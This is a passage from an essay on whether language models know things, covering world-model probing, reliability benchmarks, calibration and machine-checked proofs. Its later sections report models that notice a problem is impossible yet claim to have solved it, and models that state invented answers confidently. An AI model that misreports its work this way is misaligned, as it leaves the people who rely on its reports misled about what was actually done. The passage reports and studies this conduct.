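Language models are a hard case for Worley's argument. The first stage of training measures how well the network predicts what people write, whether or not it is true. True statements are often easy to predict because many people write them down, but so are popular mistakes. The network has no senses while it learns from text, so everything it has about the world at that stage comes from what people wrote. The training program, not the network, corrects the network's errors, much as natural selection corrected those of the bacteria that prepare for maltose. After training, the network's connections usually stay fixed.

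Whether a language model has goals is also disputed. A model that only continues a text isn't working toward anything outside the text. But developers now give language models tools, so if a programmer asks one to repair some software, it can run the program, read the error message, change the code and try again until the program works. That meets the loose definition of a goal-directed system. The "model" in "language model" means a model of text, and whether the network also contains a model of the world is a separate question.

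### Instrumental knowledge and worldly knowledge

In *From task structures to world models*, the cognitive scientist Ilker Yildirim and the philosopher L. A. Paul say that a language model has "instrumental knowledge", which they define by a set of abilities. They contrast this with "worldly" knowledge, the more ordinary kind that people have. People's knowledge draws on structured models of things and how they affect one another, so Yildirim and Paul ask how far a language model's abilities also depend on such models.

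Whether a language model knows the world can be a matter of degree. Suppose a story says that Ann put her keys in a blue bowl, carried the bowl to the shed, and later wanted to drive to work. A system that predicts the next sentence could rely on common phrases about keys, but over many such stories it would predict better if it tracked where the keys were. Yildirim and Paul suggest that language models could recover some knowledge of the world, subject to a trade-off between the demands of the tasks and the resources a world model uses. This resembles Wentworth's result about a regulator that must store as little as possible while preparing for varied tasks.

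Granting a language model only instrumental knowledge is a modest claim, because such knowledge is close to knowing how to do something. Goddu, Noë and Thompson reject even this claim in *LLMs don't know anything*. They write that "the map does not know the way home", because a map is a tool and has no home to get to. In their view, a language model is also a tool. It performs people's tasks and has none of its own, and its answers are true and relevant only by the standards of the people who read them. They also object to the word "instrumental", which psychologists use for what an animal learns about the results of its own actions, such as what Dickinson's rat learns about its lever.

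Being a tool doesn't rule out knowledge. People breed and train guide dogs for a purpose, and a guide dog still knows where the kerb is. Goddu and colleagues could answer that a dog also has goals of its own, such as finding its dinner, and the real disagreement is probably about such goals. A bacterium's goals came from natural selection, and a language model's, if it has any, came from training. Anyone who accepts that the bacterium has goals of its own but denies that the model does has to explain the difference.

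The most plausible difference between a language model's knowledge and a living thing's is its bearing on survival, because a model that gives a wrong date carries on as before. Kolchinsky and Wolpert count information as meaningful only if it helps a system keep existing. By that test, very little of a language model's information would be meaningful, but the test also excludes much of what people know.

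Goddu and colleagues also argue that prediction alone cannot supply an understanding of causes, because people get the idea of a cause from acting and from watching others act. In their example, a woman who repeatedly sees lights on a wall change from green to yellow to red can predict that green comes next without knowing that the light comes from a traffic signal outside, or what would change the sequence.

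This argument seems right about a system that only watches, which could never find out which of the robot's two lamps controls the other. But people often write about interventions, such as an electrician cutting a wire and finding that one lamp went out. A network that predicts such reports well has at least second-hand information about causes. Training by reward goes further, because a language model that changes a program, runs it and is rewarded when it works learns from the results of its own actions, roughly as the rat does. The argument is therefore weaker against current systems than it was against those that had learned only to predict text.

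### Seven differences from human judgement

Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Perc make a more detailed case against language models in *Epistemological Fault Lines Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2025). They divide human judgement into seven stages and pair each with what they consider its closest counterpart in a language model.

| Difference in | A person uses | A language model uses |
|---|---|---|
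| Grounding | Senses and social surroundings | A written prompt |
| Parsing | Perception of a situation | Division of the text into tokens |
| Experience | Memories, intuitions and concepts | Patterns in numerical codes for tokens |
| Motivation | Emotions and goals | Statistical inference |
| Causal reasoning | Reasoning that combines information | Combination of the surrounding text |
| Metacognition | Checks on confidence and error | Forced confidence and invention |
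| Value | Judgement sensitive to values | Prediction of probable text |

Someone who hears "say that again and see what happens" recognises a threat from the speaker's voice and face, but a language model that has only the transcript may treat it as a neutral remark. Cutting the text into pieces can introduce further errors, such as splitting "therapist" into "the" and "rapist".

Quattrociocchi and colleagues describe a language model as writing text by a random walk on a graph, where each step leads to a possible next word with some probability. Nothing in the walk separates true continuations from false ones, so they regard invented facts as a normal result. The model's answers are true when the probable words happen to match the facts. They think that a bigger network makes the text more fluent but brings the system no closer to knowledge. Readers may then feel that they know something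 even though nobody has judged it, and Quattrociocchi and colleagues call this condition Epistemia.

Describing a language model's output as a random walk leaves open whether the program uses some model of the world before each step. The probabilities at each step depend on everything written so far, and a program can calculate them in any way. A chess program that searches twenty moves ahead and then writes down its choice is also taking a walk through chess notation. Researchers have to look inside a language model to find out how it calculates the probabilities.

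In *Beyond Epistemia*, Cabitza and Colombo (2026) accept the warning about readers but object that the comparison between people and language models is unfair. It sets a whole person, with a body, a past, and colleagues and institutions that catch her mistakes, against a bare network without the instructions, search tools and users that surround it in practice. They point out that people are also often overconfident and often mistake correlation for cause, and that science copes with this through written records, replication and critical reviewers. They also doubt that the human and machine stages correspond at all. They compare dividing text into tokens to the movement of a pen, which is necessary for writing down a legal argument but has no bearing on whether the argument is sound.

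Cabitza and Colombo attribute knowledge to the whole practice in which people question, check and use a language model's text, not to the model itself, which they say has no lived world and takes no responsibility for what it writes. A telescope likewise contributes to astronomy without seeing anything. Still, their point about fairness matters for judging the system itself. If we assess a scientist together with her notebook and instruments, we should assess a language model together with its search engine and the programs it uses to check its work. The difference in metacognition, for example, then looks smaller.

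### Whether it is just autocomplete

The philosophers Cappelen and Dever (2025), in *Going Whole Hog*, defend the opposite view, that ChatGPT is a complete cognitive agent. They start from ordinary observations, such as that ChatGPT understands the question when someone asks it for the capital of France. They then argue from general assumptions about how mental abilities depend on one another that if it understands, it also has beliefs, goals and knowledge. Critics object that a language model can't know anything because it has no justification. Cappelen and Dever reply that it has evidence that justifies its beliefs.

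Cappelen and Dever also identify two common fallacies. The first is to argue that because a language model predicts text, it only predicts text. A hundred-dollar bill is dyed linen and cotton, but it is also worth a hundred dollars. The second, made by a more careful sceptic, is to claim that text prediction explains everything the system does. They reply that nobody has shown this. If the sceptic doesn't count understanding among the things the system does, he has assumed what he set out to prove.

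The other fallacy is to treat poor performance as evidence that there is no mind. Children give irrelevant answers and make things up, but nobody infers that they have no thoughts. Cappelen and Dever imagine aliens with perfect memories who conclude that humans are mindless because they can't recall what happened 742 days ago.

Both points are sound, but refuting bad arguments against knowledge in language models doesn't show that they know anything. The positive case depends heavily on the opening observations, and an observer's natural description can be wrong, as it probably was for the spider Portia's detour. Someone who shares Dennett's view of belief may be satisfied with a description that predicts behaviour well. For everyone else, the observation is a reason to investigate the mechanism. Cappelen and Dever deny that studying a network's internal workings can reveal its mental states.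 They may be right about consciousness, but their claim seems too strong for representations, given the experiments that altered the Sokoban network's plans.

### An Othello board inside a network

A well-known experiment of this kind used the board game Othello, in which two players place discs on a grid of 64 squares and turn over each other's discs. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a small network of the same type as a language model on lists of moves. The training data included neither the board nor the rules, but the network learned to continue a game with legal moves almost every time.

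The researchers then trained classifiers to read the state of each square from the network's internal activity, and the classifiers were usually right. When the researchers altered the activity so that it represented a disc as belonging to the other player, the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board, even for positions that no legal game could reach. So the network had a model of the board in the ordinary sense, learned from text alone.

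Later work showed that simpler classifiers can recover the board if they distinguish "my disc" from "your disc" instead of black from white. The network therefore seems to represent the board from the point of view of whoever moves next.

### Taxi routes and planets

Legal moves alone are weak evidence that a program knows the state of the board. Vafa, Chen and colleagues show this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) with a version of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until every column is full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions without any information about the board.

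They therefore proposed two tests that use longer sequences. If two sequences lead to the same state, the network should accept the same continuations after both. For instance, two taxi routes that end at the same corner allow the same onward journeys. If the sequences lead to different states, the network should accept some continuations after one that it rejects after the other.

Vafa and colleagues applied these tests to networks they had trained on turn-by-turn directions through Manhattan, based on the start and end points of real taxi rides. Their map of Manhattan had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Nearly every turn the networks proposed was possible, and they usually found the shortest route. The networks' internal activity even seemed to encode where the taxi was. But they did badly on the tests. The researchers reconstructed the street map that best fitted a network's directions,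 and it contained streets at impossible angles and flyovers that don't exist. The networks' route planning also broke down when the researchers forced them to take detours. A person who had memorised thousands of routes without forming a map might have the same trouble when a road was closed.

A second study, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025), examined how trained networks learn something new. The researchers reasoned that the way a learner generalises from a few examples reveals its picture of the world. For example, an experimenter could arbitrarily label every Othello position 0 or 1 and show a network a few labelled games. If two other games reach the same position by different moves, the network should give them the same label. It should also be able to give different positions different labels. The researchers measure these two abilities separately,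 because a network that always answered 0 would do perfectly on the first and fail the second.

The Othello networks tended to group positions more by which moves were legal next than by where the discs were. This is a little like the frog whose senses were tuned for laying eggs. The result is consistent with the earlier experiment, because a network can keep track of the board when it chooses moves and still make little use of that record when it learns a different task.

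The planets gave a more striking result. Vafa and colleagues trained a network on simulated orbits, and it predicted planets' positions accurately even in solar systems it had never met. The orbits came from Newton's law of gravitation,

F = Gm₁m₂/r²

where F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the distance halves, the force is four times as strong. The researchers then trained the network a little further, to give the force on a planet at each point of its orbit. The forces it gave were badly wrong, and the formula that best fitted them made no physical sense. For a different sample of solar systems, the best formula was different again.

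Vafa and colleagues compare the network to Kepler, who could predict orbits before Newton explained them. Kepler knew where Mars would be without having a law of gravitation, so the network's failure with forces doesn't show that it had no knowledge of positions. The network lacked flexibility, since it couldn't use what it had learned about orbits to answer a question about forces.

These results may not extend to the language models people use now. The networks that learned taxi routes, Othello games and orbits were each trained on one narrow kind of sequence, whereas a current language model's training data includes many textbooks that state Newton's law, and the model can write the law out and apply it. The taxi study also found that language models could do very well on some logic puzzle tasks while being far from having a correct model of the puzzle, but the systems it tested are now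 more than two years old. The theorem on general agents also gives some reason to expect a fuller world model in a system that succeeds at many long tasks than in one that only predicts the next turn. The studies do show that a system can predict accurately without a coherent world model, so accurate predictions alone are not enough evidence of one.

### How often the answers are right

A reliabilist cares less about the internal model than about how often the process gets things right. The best systems now do very well on many exams. In the Korea Times' *It takes only minutes for AI tool to ace all English, math CSAT questions* (2026), a reporter gave Claude Opus 5.5 the English reading and mathematics questions from South Korea's university entrance exam. The model answered all 74 correctly, by its own estimate in less than five minutes.

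Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues (2026), in *Humanity’s First Exam*, asked much easier questions, such as how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Their 544 questions come in groups of four close variants, each group based on a question that at least one earlier system got wrong. On a single try, the five strongest systems each got between 96% and 98% right. When Kelly and colleagues gave credit only for consistent success across repeated tries and variants, the average for those five dropped to 85.8%, and one weaker system scored 18.6%.

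Part of this drop is arithmetic. A system that is right 97% of the time, with random errors, will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time. People also make mistakes when asked enough easy questions. The figures may also soon be out of date, since Google's *We’re launching Humanity’s First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon to test LLM reliability* reports significant progress on the exam in the previous six months.

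Consistency matters for knowledge because it helps to separate ability from luck. *EarthRecord* (2026), a test on satellite images, gave each system the same 226 questions three times. Its results allow a rough estimate of how many right answers were lucky.

| System | Right on an average pass | Right on all three passes | Right answers that were to questions it never got wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
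| Claude Opus 5.5 | 89% | 85% | 96% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 81% | 77% | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 62% | 41% | 66% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 40% | 19% | 46% |

More than half of GPT-6 Luna's right answers were to questions it got wrong on another pass. In those cases it resembles the heating timer whose owner guessed the time, and a reliabilist should hesitate to say it knew the answer. Very few of Opus 5.5's right answers were like this. When Opus 5.5 was wrong, it was usually wrong on all three passes, which suggests a lasting gap in its abilities rather than a slip.

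Reliability also varies with the kind of question. GPT-6 Sol answered 190 of the satellite questions correctly on all three passes, compared with 174 for GPT-6 Astra. But on a set of 25 engineering problems in *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem yet still report it as solved* (2026), Astra solved all 25 in every run and Sol solved only 16 in all three, although their scores on the first run were too close to show which was better. Anyone who says that a language model knows something therefore has to specify the range of questions, just as they would for the person who judges fruit by its colour.

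Language models are particularly weak at vision. In Kelly and colleagues' exam, 73% of wrong answers were failures of visual perception, and extra time to reason helped much less with these than with text. Even so, current models can take in images, which makes them less cut off from the world than training on text alone would. Quattrociocchi and colleagues consider this access second-hand because the models don't move about and explore. But a photograph of mugs carries information about them, and a person who has only the photograph can still count them.

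### Whether a language model can tell what it doesn't know

Even a system that is often wrong could know a good deal if it could tell its good answers from its bad ones, as the macaques seemed to do when they declined memory tests. DeVilling argues that reward training works against this. People who compare answers tend to prefer full and confident ones to "I don't know", so the system learns to sound sure. In October 2024 he asked a commercial language model for the time in Tokyo. It had no clock, but it answered 3:47 p.m., and apologised when he challenged it.

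A small calculation shows how the scoring matters. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns nothing and a wrong answer loses c points. If the system is right with probability p, it should answer whenever

p > c/(1 + c)

Suppose a language model is trained on questions where a right answer earns 1 point and declining to answer earns 0. If wrong answers lose nothing, the model scores best by always guessing, however little it knows. If they lose 4 points, it scores best by answering only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. A model trained under the first rule can give many false answers because its training did not penalize them.

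The system might still have a good estimate of its own reliability and fail to express it. DeVilling imagines a language model that is 70% confident about each of 50 answers and gets exactly 35 right, so its confidence matches its accuracy. But if it states every answer flatly, its users will trust all 50 and be wrong about 15.

DeVilling goes too far when he says that truth has no influence on the reward. Where a program checks the answer, a confident mistake scores no better than a hesitant one. His examples are from 2024, and more recent systems sometimes withhold an answer. In the entrance exam test, the free version of ChatGPT answered 34 of the 46 mathematics questions, 32 of them correctly, and marked the other 12 as unconfirmed. Perplexity left two questions unanswered because it couldn't reliably recover a chart and a graph from the files. Its one wrong answer was about a triangle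 inside a prism. According to its later explanation, it had submitted this answer without completing a reliable calculation, but that explanation may itself be invented.

These are encouraging signs from one uncontrolled test. ChatGPT was right on 94% of the questions it answered, but this alone doesn't show that it declined the right ones. As in the macaque experiments, we would need to know how it would have done on the 12 it declined if it had been made to answer. If it had got most of them wrong, it tended to decline when it didn't know the answer, whereas if most were right, it was only being cautious. An experimenter could find out by asking the same questions many times, with and without permission to decline.

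The engineering study concerns a worse failure, in which a language model notices that a problem is impossible but still reports that it has solved it. The study pairs impossible problems with similar solvable ones, so that a system can't do well by rejecting everything. If a system has noticed that there is no solution, the fault lies in what it does with that information. Someone who hears only the final report doesn't learn that the problem is impossible, and may be worse off than if the system had noticed nothing and left the problem alone.

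Asking several times can expose some of this uncertainty, since answers that disagree can't all be right. It is less useful for finding consistent mistakes. There were 33 satellite questions that Opus 5.5 didn't always get right, and it got 20 of them wrong on every pass. If it gave the same wrong answer each time, repetition would only make that answer look more trustworthy. Catching such errors takes a different kind of check. For two probability questions in the entrance exam, Opus 5.5 wrote a short program that listed all the possibilities, then compared the result with its own answer.

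### Proofs that a machine has checked

The strictest check of this kind is a formal proof. A language model can write a proof in the language of a program such as Lean, which tests every step against a small set of logical rules and rejects the proof if any fails. Kelly and colleagues mention two results from 2026 that depend on such checking. One is progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid flow. The other is a formalisation in Lean of the generalised Riemann hypothesis, a statement with many consequences for prime numbers.

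Checking proofs with Lean makes the whole process more reliable. Suppose a language model proves a certain theorem correctly in only 5% of its attempts. Its unchecked proofs would be nearly worthless as evidence. But if it makes 100 independent attempts and Lean rejects the bad ones, the chance that at least one good proof remains is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99.4%. A proof that Lean accepts is almost certainly valid, no matter how many attempts failed before it.

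Lean only checks proofs, and finding a long one takes ability, so the knowledge need not belong to Lean or to the people who run it. If random typing happened to produce a proof that passed, it would succeed by luck, like the wind-blown arrow in Sosa's example. But a system that regularly finds difficult proofs seems to succeed through ability. On Sosa's account, whether it has animal knowledge of the theorem then depends mainly on whether it has beliefs.

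A proof also partly meets Brandom's demand for reasons. It gives a reason for every step that anyone with the right software can check, which is more than most people can do for most of what they know. Brandom could still say that the system has not committed itself to anything, since it faces no consequences if the proof is wrong. Goddu and colleagues would compare the system to a better abacus, a tool that knows nothing.

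Lean establishes only that the theorem, as written in Lean's language, follows from the axioms. A person still has to check that this formal statement matches what mathematicians meant by the original.

The guarantee also requires no perception, since someone who had never left a dark room could prove that there are infinitely many primes. But Worley's argument is about the physical world, and a proof can't show whether the robot's garden door still sticks. To find that out, a language model needs a camera, a recent report or a robot that can push the door.
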